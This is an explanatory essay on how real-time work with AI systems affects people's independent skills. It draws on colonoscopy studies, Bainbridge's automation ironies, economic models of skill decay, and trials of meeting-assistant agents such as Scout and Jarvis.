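# Working with AI in real time while keeping the ability to decide without it

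## What real-time collaboration is and what people stand to lose

Real-time collaboration is work in which a person and an AI system act on the same task at the same time, so that the AI's contribution arrives before the person decides. Colonoscopy, the examination of the large intestine with a camera, is one example. *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze*, an ethnographic study, describes a doctor examining a sedated patient while the camera's pictures appear on a monitor. Software analyses the same pictures and marks possible growths on the screen. The doctor looks and decides whether to remove the tissue or move on.

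The software in that room is an insight-surfacing agent, which is an AI agent that follows live work and offers relevant information without making the decision. Others listen to a meeting or follow a document while someone edits it. The help can be substantial. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports a pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients. With the software on, the share of examinations that found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) rose by 20%, and the rate of missed adenomas fell by 55%.

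Those figures describe assisted performance, which is how well a person does with the AI available. Unassisted performance, which is how well the same person does with the AI switched off, can fall while assisted performance rises. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported that unassisted detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the software was introduced. Other researchers dispute this finding.

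### Who acts and who decides

Engineers have graded automation by degree since Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's scales for AI agents back to it. A coarser division is enough for examining what people can still do alone.

| Arrangement | Who does the work | Who decides | What it would look like in colonoscopy |
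|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The AI | The AI | Software steers the camera, classifies the growths and removes them |
| Review | The AI | The person, afterwards | Software reads the recorded video and drafts a report, which the doctor corrects or signs |
| Real-time collaboration | The person, with contributions from the AI | The person, during the work | Software marks possible growths while the doctor searches |

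The borders blur in practice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator plans and drives the work, and the agent carries out nothing without the operator's approval. This is real-time collaboration in its clearest form. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, sometimes in parallel, so an agent that summarises the reports while the user analyses the data is already handing over finished work for review. (Anyone comparing scales should watch the word "consultant". Feng and colleagues use it for a person whom the agent consults. In another scale that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, the consultant is the AI.)

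Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can restrict a very capable agent to making suggestions, so an organisation does not have to hand over a task just because a model can do it.

Real-time collaboration is often proposed as the way to keep people capable. The AI company Thinking Machines makes part of the case in *Interaction Models*, which announces a model that takes in sound, video and text, and answers in sound and text, in slices of 200 milliseconds. The company argues that in most real work, people cannot specify everything at the start and walk away, and that they get pushed out because the interface has no room for them. Feng and colleagues write that keeping the user in charge of the whole workflow particularly suits people who are developing or honing an ability.

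But a person can be present without practising. The doctor with the marking software still steers and decides about each growth, but the software has taken over part of the search, and detection depends on searching well. It therefore matters which mental work the person keeps doing. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with learners who used chatbot-style assistants, distinguishes interactions that replace cognitive work from those that sustain the learner's own engagement. Even the supportive kind had modest results. On a later unaided test, participants who had received feedback meant to make them think about their own thinking scored close to people who had worked without AI, and no design in the experiment gives reason to expect a larger gain. *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance (accepting AI output when it is wrong) as a risk even at the lowest level of agent autonomy.

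### What independent capability consists of

Independent capability is what a person can do and judge to a required standard without the AI's help, including noticing when the AI is wrong. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) asks whether people keep this capability when the AI is unavailable or when its output is contested or mistaken. These situations require different abilities, and a person can keep some while losing others.

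The most obvious thing people stand to lose is the ability to do the task themselves. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of accountants who had used an automated system without AI for more than a decade. Once the system was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job.

Judging a case means working out what the situation is and what it calls for. In diagnosis, Greengrass breaks this down into generating possible explanations, weighing the evidence and telling close alternatives apart. A doctor could keep the manual skill needed for colonoscopy and still get worse at deciding whether a faint patch of tissue matters.

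To notice an AI's errors, people need a view of their own to compare its output with, and the habit of making the comparison. Subject knowledge alone may not be enough. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. We can't tell from that figure how many of these students lacked the knowledge to catch the errors and how many didn't check. Greengrass calls not checking "metacognitive offloading", meaning that the person stops asking whether the reasoning is adequate and leaves that judgment to the machine as well.

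People can also lose the willingness to disagree. They may notice a doubtful output and still defer to it, because the software has a better average record or because overriding it means writing an explanation. If this happens often enough, they stop providing a second opinion. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) summarises a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues, in whose model people unknowingly lose the knowledge that only they had.

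### Why good results during the work prove little

All of these abilities can decline, or fail to develop, while the results look excellent. Psychologists distinguish learning from performance. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that helps people remember later and use a skill in new settings. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it. The review collects experiments in which one improves while the other gets worse.

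The experiments on guidance most closely resemble working with an AI. In one, people practised tracking a target with a joystick, some while another person physically guided their movements. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched. Studies of memory for text found a similar pattern. Students who reread a passage recalled more of it after five minutes than students who had tried to recall it, but after two days, and again after a week, the students who had practised recall remembered more. The participants had predicted that rereading would work better. People take ease in the moment as a sign that they are learning, so their own reports are weak evidence of how much they have learned.

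One explanation distinguishes how firmly a memory connects with other knowledge ("storage strength") from how easily it comes to mind ("retrieval strength"). On this theory, the easier something already is to retrieve, the less another round of practice adds to its storage strength. An agent that puts the answer on the screen would then improve immediate performance but remove the effort that builds storage strength. However, difficulty helps only when the learner can overcome it, and these experiments mostly used fairly simple tasks and did not involve AI. Greengrass extends the finding to clinical work by arguing that each case is also an occasion to exercise one's reasoning or leave it unexercised. That seems plausible, but it goes beyond what the experiments tested. It is safer to conclude that rising assisted performance is no evidence either way about what people could do alone.

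### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects skilled operators, as opposed to learners, in settings such as process plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator still has to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

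Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated process "may now be an inexperienced one", and inexperienced operators tend to overshoot and send the process swinging around its target. Operators are called to take over when something is already wrong, so they need to be more skilled than average just when lack of practice has made them less skilled. Knowledge also fades without use. Recall depends on how often knowledge is used, and operators develop a working understanding of a plant only by applying what they know and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

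The operator also needs a picture of the current state of the process, which takes time to build. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must act quickly after a long quiet spell doesn't have that picture.

Watching is no easier. Vigilance experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively monitor a display where little happens. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. A deeper problem is that the operator must check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than he does. At best, he can judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called checking them "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the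 greatest investment in training their operators.

Much of the damage Bainbridge described comes from taking the operator out of live control. In real-time collaboration the person stays in control, as the doctor does with the colonoscope. But Bainbridge also considered computers that only advise. She wrote that a person following advice reacts more slowly and in a less integrated way than one who generates the actions himself, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She cited a study in which computer aid made overall results worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

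Bainbridge reasoned from research on memory and attention, and did not measure whether people lost skill when computers advised them. Direct evidence about AI's effect on skill is still scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly addressed whether clinicians lose skill, the colonoscopy study.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and automation bias

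Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had, through lack of practice. The word can also mean that a task comes to need less skill than before, the sense that *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) gives first. A job may become easier without the person in it losing any skill, and independent capability depends on the person's skill.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it. (Abdulnour and colleagues add "mis-skilling", in which AI errors reinforce wrong habits.) According to the medical publisher JMIR, Liu and colleagues propose that never-skilling happens in several ways. Students may never develop the reasoning, never learn when to trust an output and when to verify it, or lose the ability to recognise their own uncertainty. An examination of factual knowledge could easily miss all of these problems.

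Deskilling should be easier to detect and reverse than never having learned the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that earlier assessments recorded the competence, so a decline is visible, and that bringing back the practice is a simple remedy in principle. Someone who never had the skill has no earlier score for comparison. Even with an earlier score, the decline is visible only if the person is tested without the AI.

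Automation bias is the tendency to act on an automated system's output, or lack of output, without enough checking. Greengrass distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission. In colonoscopy, a doctor would make an error of omission by passing over a growth because the software didn't mark it, and an error of commission by removing harmless tissue because the software did. In the pooled trials, doctors with the software removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless, and this may partly reflect errors of commission. The reviewers suggest that the software distinguishes these polyps poorly from adenomas. Ordinary caution by the doctors could also explain some of the increase.

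*AI as Teammate* links the bias to the loss of skill. Each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, but repeated delegation erodes the skill. This presumably makes the AI's next output harder to check.

### Why it matters if the AI is usually there

One fair objection is that a decline in unassisted performance may matter little if the AI is good and always available. Satellite navigation has eroded people's sense of direction, but most of them still get where they are going. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a person and AI together are often more capable than before, and that the field evidence that the person alone becomes less capable is thin and contested. The strength of the objection depends on why we want people to be capable on their own.

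One reason to keep the ability to decide without AI is that the service can fail. Outages affect live agents more than agents that deliver finished work later, because someone who needs a report can often wait until the service returns, while a clinician with a sedated patient can't. Thinking Machines acknowledges that the experience of using its model "degrades significantly" without a good connection.

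Another is oversight. Organisations count on people to catch the AI's mistakes, and in some fields the law does too. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how people who become passive supervisors lose the awareness they need to spot anomalies, challenge outputs or step in. Better AI does not straightforwardly solve this, because rarer errors are harder to stay alert for and, by Bainbridge's reasoning, a checker who is worse than the machine can't judge its decisions well. For some tasks, that is probably a reason to build better automatic checks and to stop pretending that human sign-off adds safety.

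The last reason is that people have an interest in judging for themselves, even if the AI never fails. According to *Brainrot* (2026), the effects of over-reliance include losing agency over one's skills and losing the meaning that people find in mastering something. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She thought monitoring without the skill to take over was among the worst kinds of job, boring yet very responsible. In a survey of US health-care workers that Lenharo cites, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, argues in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that people also have a duty to be able to account for their actions, and a doctor who removed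 tissue because a mark appeared on a screen has little to tell the patient.

These reasons call for different abilities. During an outage, people mainly need to be able to do the task. To oversee an AI, they need to notice its errors and be willing to disagree with it. Their personal interest is mostly in being able to judge cases themselves. Buying a second AI system as a backup may solve the problem of outages, but it won't make an organisation's staff any better at catching either system's wrong answers.

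## Deciding which abilities people must keep

Few organisations can keep every ability fully practised, because practice without the AI takes time and the work done during it may be worse. If a law or professional rule requires an ability, people must keep it. For the rest, someone has to list the abilities the job uses and decide which ones justify the practice time and the risk of worse work.

### Listing and sorting the abilities

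The abilities a job requires are easier to identify by following a few real cases from start to finish, including one that went badly, than by reading a job description, which lists only duties. At each point where the person does or decides something, the reviewer can note what the AI contributes, what the person would have to do if it stopped responding, and how the person would find out if it was wrong. The last question often turns up abilities nobody had listed, because they leave no trace when all goes well.

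Each ability then goes into one of three groups. People keep some at full standard, so that they can do the whole task properly without the AI. They keep others at a minimum standard, meaning that they can carry on safely for a while or stop safely, and can recognise a case that is beyond them. They may let the rest lapse. Most of the sorting depends on four criteria.

An organization can start by estimating separately how often the AI is unavailable and how often it is wrong, because everyone in the room notices an outage but a wrong answer usually looks like a right one. A supplier's average accuracy is only a rough guide to how often the AI will be wrong, since the supplier may have measured it on easier cases.

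When nobody can step in, the harm depends largely on how long the work can wait. A team can record the longest safe delay for each ability.

Whether a team can safely let a skill lapse depends on whether it could relearn the skill within the warning it would get before losing the AI. If a supplier gives six months' notice, a team can let go of a skill that takes six weeks to relearn. It is easy to overestimate how well people have kept a skill. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) notes that retention depends on overlearning, which is practice beyond the point of first mastery, and that working through an AI can give a false impression of repetition. Someone whose log shows 300 cases may no longer be able to do one alone. Skills also fade unevenly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research on airline pilots by Casner and colleagues (2014), in which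 automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened the pilots' grasp of the situation and their ability to diagnose failures. There is therefore more reason to suspect loss in the thinking parts of a job than in the manual ones.

The last criterion is whether people need the skill to check the AI, which they often do. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) argues that people need deep knowledge of a field to tell when to trust, modify or override an output. But some checks need very little knowledge. A clerk can compare a quoted figure with the original document without knowing how it was calculated.

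People should keep an ability at full standard if they need it to check the AI's work, or if lacking it would cause serious harm before help could arrive. They may let it lapse if the work can wait, errors are easy to spot by other means and relearning is quick. For example, suppose a hospital's colonoscopy software marks growths, proposes a date for the next examination and drafts the report.

| Ability | If the AI goes silent | If the AI is wrong | Group |
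|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the bowel for growths | The doctor needs it at once | Only a doctor who is also searching will notice a growth the software missed | Full standard |
| Deciding whether a marked patch needs removing | The doctor needs it at once | The doctor has to judge the mark | Full standard |
| Working out when the patient should return | The answer can wait a day | A colleague can compare the date with written guidance | Minimum |
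| Composing the report from scratch | A plainer report will do | The doctor can compare the draft with what happened | May lapse |

Team members don't all need to keep the same abilities. A department of twenty might need only four people to keep a particular ability, provided one of them is always on duty.

### The case for letting skills lapse

The strongest objection is that this wastes people's time. If the AI already does a task better, people produce worse work during the hours they practice by hand, and their input may also make joint decisions worse.

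There is good evidence for the second half of that. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives the main results in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64). But on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23), so complementarity, where the pair beats both, was not the normal result. The result depended heavily on who was stronger. The combination scored 0.46 above the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better.

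Most of these experiments used simple classifiers that predate today's language models, and their results varied enormously, so the averages are an unreliable guide to any particular workplace. But the age of the systems isn't clearly an argument for preserving human skills, because as AI improves, it outperforms people at more tasks. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in the same review, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnosis, while physicians had a median score of 76% with it and 74% without it.

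People have also let some skills go without regret. Two meta-analyses of classroom research, covering 79 and 54 studies, found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) accept that handing thinking to AI can lead to skill decay, but they say the risk depends on how people use it and that basic cognitive abilities may be more resilient than particular skills. Calculators are a limited precedent for AI, though, because they are almost never wrong and the student still has to decide what to calculate.

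The objection ignores what happens when the AI isn't working. Vaccaro and colleagues' averages compare teams with "the AI alone", which requires a working AI, so they can't be used to estimate the harm from an outage. They also can't show whether the same people would have done better or worse with less skill of their own.

An average can hide differences in how people work with the same AI. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, concludes that users shape their relationship with the AI by how they behave, and that the task does not determine it.

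The objection seems right for the many abilities where the AI is clearly stronger, people can check its output without having the skill, and the work can wait. It fails where people have to take over quickly or catch errors that nothing else will catch.

### What the formal models add

Several groups of economists and management researchers have built mathematical models of this trade-off. The models assume a rate at which skill fades, so they provide no evidence of the actual rate. They are useful for working out what follows from the assumptions and which assumptions the result depends on.

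*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI outperforms its worker but sometimes fails, leaving the worker to do the task alone. The firm chooses how much work to give the worker. Giving the worker more always lowers output today, because the worker is weaker than the AI. A firm that looks only one period ahead therefore leaves everything to the AI. This result formalizes the objection above. If the firm plans over two periods, the worker's skill has value as a fallback.

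Skill in this model erodes when the AI does the work and grows when the worker stays involved. The share of involvement that just keeps skill level is

*h* = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the probability that the AI fails, γ is the rate of erosion and φ is the rate of learning. In one illustration Singh and colleagues set γ at 0.3 and φ at 0.5. With those values, a worker facing an AI that fails 45% of the time needs an involvement of about 57%. If the AI fails 2% of the time, the figure is about 97%. The rarer the failures, the more everyday work a person must do to stay ready for them, and the less a firm gains by paying for it. Bainbridge's irony appears here as a formula.

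The firm sets a target of just enough skill to take over when the AI fails, and puts most effort into its weakest workers because they are the cheapest to train to that level. This is close to the "minimum" group above. The only feature of the AI that affects the choice is its future failure rate, not how good it will be when it works.

If workers can instead move between two firms that pay the same wages, they prefer the job that builds more skill, so a firm may invest most in people just below the AI's level. But workers take their skill with them when they leave. In one numerical example, one firm trains fully and the other not at all, and the firm that doesn't train earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47) by hiring people the other has trained. When workers care little about which job builds skill, both firms invest less than a firm whose workers cannot leave.

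Two of the model's assumptions limit what an employer can conclude from this. The first is that workers who are already as good as the AI keep their skill whatever they do, so the model cannot show experts getting worse. The second is that a weaker worker's involvement always does net harm while the AI is running. In the model, catching the AI's errors is therefore never worthwhile, although it is a main reason for keeping people skilled.

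*Use It or Slowly Lose It* (Siderius, Shumsky and Taylor, 2026) models AI errors that come without warning. Shumsky and Taylor explain the model in *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, a Tuck School of Business podcast interview. In the model, a worker can check the AI's output, which takes effort, or pass it along unchecked. Because the worker doesn't bear the full cost of a mistake, the firm has to pay the worker to stay vigilant. Workers who stop checking gradually lose the expertise they need to check.

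In this model, people stay alert when an AI is predictably bad, and relaxing does little damage when it is perfect. Problems arise in between, when the AI is right often enough that people are tempted to stop checking it. Shumsky describes an AI that, in his own work, produced a perfect proof for one problem and, minutes later, "complete garbage" for another. In this middle range, a better AI can even reduce profits, because the firm must spend more to keep people checking. Taylor doubts that progress will move organisations out of this range, because they respond to better AI by giving it harder problems.

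In the model, skill fades slowly for simple tasks and much faster for complex ones. Complex tasks often end up with either mostly non-experts who rely on the AI or highly skilled experts who stay fully engaged. If that is right, a "minimum" standard may be a poor choice for complex abilities, since people would put a lot of effort into keeping a partial skill and still miss errors. Shumsky adds that easier relearning can make people less vigilant, because they expect to catch up later.

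Other models lead to similar conclusions in different ways. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), people who are poor at checking the AI's work delegate too much to it as it improves, and quality falls, even though everyone behaves rationally. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, find that a manager who fully foresees the loss of skill may still choose it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) derives a general decline in skill from more AI assistance, but this result follows almost directly from the assumption that the AI's help and the worker's effort are perfect substitutes.

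*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI affects the knowledge of a whole community. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as this patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. People who work out a case themselves also add a little to the community's shared stock of general knowledge, but they gain almost nothing personally from doing so, so they ignore it when deciding how much effort to make. The AI supplies only knowledge of the case, which improves the immediate decision but reduces the effort that adds to the shared stock.

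The stock *X* is a measure of precision, and it changes from one generation to the next as follows:

1 / *X*(next) = 1 / (*X* + λ*Ie*) + Σ²

Here *e* is each person's effort, *I* is the size of the group that shares what it learns, λ is the general knowledge gained per unit of effort, and Σ² is the rate at which old knowledge goes out of date. When effort falls, the stock of general knowledge shrinks, which makes effort less rewarding, so effort falls further. If effort responds strongly enough to incentives and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge falls to zero from any starting point, even though the advice on individual cases stays accurate. The remedy that follows is, strangely, to make AI less accurate on purpose. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

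That conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model makes its choices as one identical group and never overlaps with the next, and argues that adding the missing generation would change the central results. The basic version also assumes that AI contributes no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that if AI can generate some new knowledge by itself, the stock of general knowledge settles at a low level above zero. The predicted collapse looks least convincing in fields where AI already makes discoveries.

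Even a weaker version of the argument affects which abilities people must keep. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people took their questions to AI. An employer who lets a skill lapse because staff could relearn it in three months assumes that someone will still be there to teach them. If every employer does the same, no one will be left to teach the skill, and the three-month estimate will be wrong for all of them.

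### A worked example

An invented example shows how the criteria combine. A team handles 10,000 cases a year with a live AI that is down for 200 of them. During outages, practised staff are right 80% of the time and unpractised staff 65%. Practice therefore prevents 30 errors a year.

In the other 9,800 cases, the AI is wrong 3% of the time, or 294 times. Practised staff catch and correct half of these errors and unpractised staff 30%, a difference of about 59. In total, practice prevents about 89 errors a year. Two-thirds of these are AI mistakes that staff catch, although people usually give outages as the reason for keeping a skill.

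The balance shifts as the AI improves, if everything else stays the same.

| AI's error rate | Extra AI errors caught | Errors prevented in outages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 59 | 30 | 89 |
| 1% | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 30 | 32 |

Below an error rate of about 1.5%, outages account for most of the value, and practice should concentrate on doing the task alone.

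Everything else probably won't stay the same. People find it harder to stay alert for rare errors, and the errors that remain may be the kind that practised people miss too. If the gap in catch rates narrowed from 20 percentage points to 10, the 59 errors in the top row would become 29.

The example also assumes that nobody overrules the AI when it is right. At a 3% error rate, the AI gives 9,506 right answers. If practised staff are more confident, and wrongly overrule those answers at a rate 0.6 percentage points higher than unpractised staff do, they add about 57 errors and cancel nearly all the gain from catching the AI's mistakes. This is one way to get the result Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI outperforms the person. An organisation should count bad overrides as carefully as good ones when it tests its people.

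The final consideration is how much time practice takes for each error it prevents. Suppose 20 people each need two hours a month to stay in practice, or 480 hours a year in total. At a 3% error rate, that is between five and six hours per error prevented, which is little time to spend preventing a missed cancer but a lot for a misfiled invoice. At 0.1%, it is 15 hours. If the team could also postpone the 200 outage cases until the AI came back, practice would prevent only about two errors a year, at about 245 hours each, and for most kinds of work the team could let that ability lapse.

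## Building an agent that offers information during live work

When an insight-surfacing agent points out a missing fact and fetches it, the people in the room don't have to notice the gap or work out where to look. An organisation that has decided which abilities its people must keep can therefore check which of those abilities each step in the agent's working cycle would replace.

In each cycle, the agent follows the conversation or task, detects a gap in what people know, scores its urgency, searches, picks a moment, and presents a short contribution with its source. Four recent prototypes carry out these steps in different ways. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called Scout that joins a group's text chat. *InsightToast* (Abolnejadian and Brehmer, 2026) listens to a meeting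 and shows notes at the edge of the screen. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) joins a video call and speaks. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is an agent in smart glasses for everyday activities such as shopping and commuting.

| Agent | What it follows | Where it searches | How it contributes | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | Text chat | The open web | A chat message | The whole group |
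| InsightToast | Speech in a meeting | A document collection and the web | Short notes and charts | Everyone gets a notice and opens the note individually |
| Jarvis | Speech in a video call | One document shared beforehand | Speech, with the source on screen | The whole group |
| ProAgent | Camera, sound, motion and location | Tools such as timetables and price lookups | Text in the glasses or audio | The wearer |

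### Following the work and detecting a gap

Text chat is the easiest kind of work to follow, because the record of who wrote what is exact. With speech, software has to transcribe the words and work out who said them. Jarvis's transcription sometimes failed on names and numbers, which are often what needs checking. Jarvis also relies on a separate audio stream for each caller, so people sitting around one table would be harder to follow. For physical tasks, the obstacle is power, because constant video drains the battery in a pair of smart glasses. ProAgent therefore leaves low-power motion and location sensors running and takes a picture once a minute, or every five seconds when the wearer is moving or near somewhere relevant.

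A language model detects gaps by classifying the latest exchanges. Jarvis detects three kinds of problem: someone contradicts the document, the group needs a fact that the document contains, or someone attributes a claim to the document that it doesn't make. In all other cases, it is meant to stay silent. InsightToast uses looser signals, such as hedged claims and requests for clarification.

A narrow definition of when the agent should act makes it possible to judge whether it was right to do so. A broad definition catches more moments but also produces more false alarms. InsightToast's detector caught 99% of the moments that a researcher judged to need a search, but 30% of its detections were false alarms.

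An agent can also answer only when asked, leaving people to notice when they need information. The argument for offering information unprompted is that people can't ask about a mistake they haven't noticed, and in an unfamiliar field they may not know what to search for. Several InsightToast participants struggled to find keywords when they had only ordinary search tools. But noticing what you don't know is an ability, and people get less practice at it when the agent volunteers information. One participant was pleased that, with InsightToast, "I didn't have to think of a question to ask".

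Agents that wait for questions can still help. Schumann and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which groups picking a fantasy baseball team could question a bot supplied with statistics. Members contributed more evenly with the bot present, and 85% of participants thought it had strengthened their decisions, although the study did not adequately measure accuracy. If people must stay fully able to spot gaps themselves, a sensible default is for the agent to answer questions and volunteer information only when an error has gone uncorrected.

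### Scoring urgency and searching

Scout's language model scores each recent exchange for urgency. A direct question or a specific factual doubt scores high, while background that would only enrich the discussion can wait. Jarvis uses a count instead, and by default acts only after detecting the same problem twice without anyone resolving it in between. A count is easy to audit, but it applies the same threshold to a wrong page number and a wrong dose. A score can in principle distinguish them, if the model estimates consequences well. An organisation can rely less on those estimates by listing in advance the facts that would change a decision, such as doses, deadlines and legal limits, and giving them top priority.

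An agent that can search more sources can offer more information, but its contributions are harder to check. Jarvis can use only the shared document, which its software splits into numbered sentences. The model cites sentences by number, the software looks up the originals, and Jarvis stays silent if a contribution has no valid citation. In simulated conversations, Jarvis let 166 false statements pass, and 117 of them were facts taken from a different paper, which this restriction kept it from looking up.

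Scout can search the whole web, which suits questions about tonight's game, but nobody can vet its sources in advance. InsightToast mainly searches a collection the organisation has chosen, and it turns each gap into several queries. For example, it turns a worry about the regulatory risks of a tougher emissions target into separate searches on reporting rules, feasibility and past enforcement. This can raise considerations nobody had thought of, but it is slow. When a remark led to a note, processing took 29 seconds on average, and by then the conversation may have moved on.

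### Choosing the moment

Scout weighs urgency against how much conversation has passed since it last contributed. Jarvis also waits to give people a chance to correct themselves. At every turn, a separate check looks for the correct fact in what participants have just said, and Jarvis drops its contribution if the fact is there. Oh and colleagues tested this on simulated conversations in which a speaker makes an error and then corrects it. With the waiting and checking, Jarvis stayed silent after the correction in 97% of cases. Without them, it stayed silent in 16% and spoke before the correction in 80%.

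This may be the most useful feature in the four designs for keeping people capable, because they get the first chance to catch an error. They have little time to do so, though, and in live meetings participants resolved only 19 of 223 errors and open questions before Jarvis prepared a contribution. A longer wait would leave more of this work to people but also let more errors stand. No one has yet tested whether waiting preserves people's skill.

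How much delay people accept depends on the work. Yang and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to record 92 hours of daily life and mark when they would have welcomed help. The window in which help was acceptable averaged 2.8 minutes, far longer than a correction stays useful in a conversation. Before ProAgent shows a reminder, it checks that the wearer is still looking at the same thing and that it hasn't just shown a similar one. When the researchers removed these checks, the number of reminders nearly doubled but ProAgent chose moments to help about as accurately as before, so the extra reminders did almost nothing but interrupt the wearer.

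### Presenting the contribution

Speech reaches people whose eyes and hands are busy, but it uses up the group's time and nobody can skim it. A note at the edge of the screen is easier to ignore, which makes it better for background information and worse for an urgent warning. As a compromise, Jarvis can also raise a virtual hand and speak only when someone invites it to. Of 23 participants, ten preferred this, five preferred that it speak without waiting for an invitation, and eight said it depended. The median wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, but a tenth of the waits were over 50 seconds.

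When the whole group sees the agent's contribution, everyone has the same information and anyone can challenge it. But a public correction can embarrass whoever made the mistake, especially in front of a superior. One participant called being corrected "over and over" by Jarvis "a little embarrassing". A private cue avoids this, but the others can't check what that person was told. For joint decisions, a shared view seems the better default, perhaps with a private warning first when someone misquotes a figure.

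Message length also matters. InsightToast limits its text notes to 280 characters under a title of at most five words, and Jarvis keeps corrections to 25 words. In Jarvis's trial, participants' average rating of how well they could check an answer rose from 2.26 to 4.65 out of 5 when the cited page appeared on screen, and the number who reported looking at the source rose from 8 to 18. The feature always came later in the session, so familiarity may explain part of the rise.

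An agent can offer facts or opinions. An opinion is quicker to use, and the agent's may be better than the group's, but it can sway a decision before people have weighed the evidence. Software that suggests replies to customer-support staff goes further and supplies the words. Schumann and colleagues designed Scout to give evidence and reasoning without predicting who would win.

### What the trials found

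Schumann and colleagues recruited baseball fans online and put them in groups of four or five to forecast 34 Major League games over five days. Each discussion lasted four and a half minutes. For every question, half the groups had Scout and half didn't, and they swapped after each question. The groups predicted either which team would win and by how much, or whether the total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line.

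Scout improved groups' forecasts of the winner but had no detectable effect on their forecasts of total runs. Software placed each group's forecast of the winner on a scale from −2 to +2, and the average distance from the actual result was 25% smaller with Scout (p = .006). Groups with Scout picked the winner 76.4% of the time (42 of 55), compared with 60.0% (33 of 55) for groups without it.

The trial doesn't establish that such agents help with one kind of question and not the other, because the direct test of that difference missed the usual threshold (p = .059). Schumann and colleagues suggest that the fans knew too little about run totals to use the facts. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, but if it is right, the agent would become less useful as its users lost their own skill.

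There are other reasons for caution. Luck probably explains some of the gain, because the bookmakers' odds implied that the groups with Scout would be right 56.2% of the time, and a lasting lead of 20 percentage points over bookmakers would be extraordinary. Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, which makes both the agent and the chat platform. After the sessions, 77% of participants said their groups had forecast better with Scout, but the games were not until that evening, so they were presumably judging how the discussion had felt.

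Nobody tested the participants afterwards without the agent. The rounds without Scout show what it added at the time, but not whether people would forecast better or worse alone after months of using it. The InsightToast and Jarvis trials didn't test this either.

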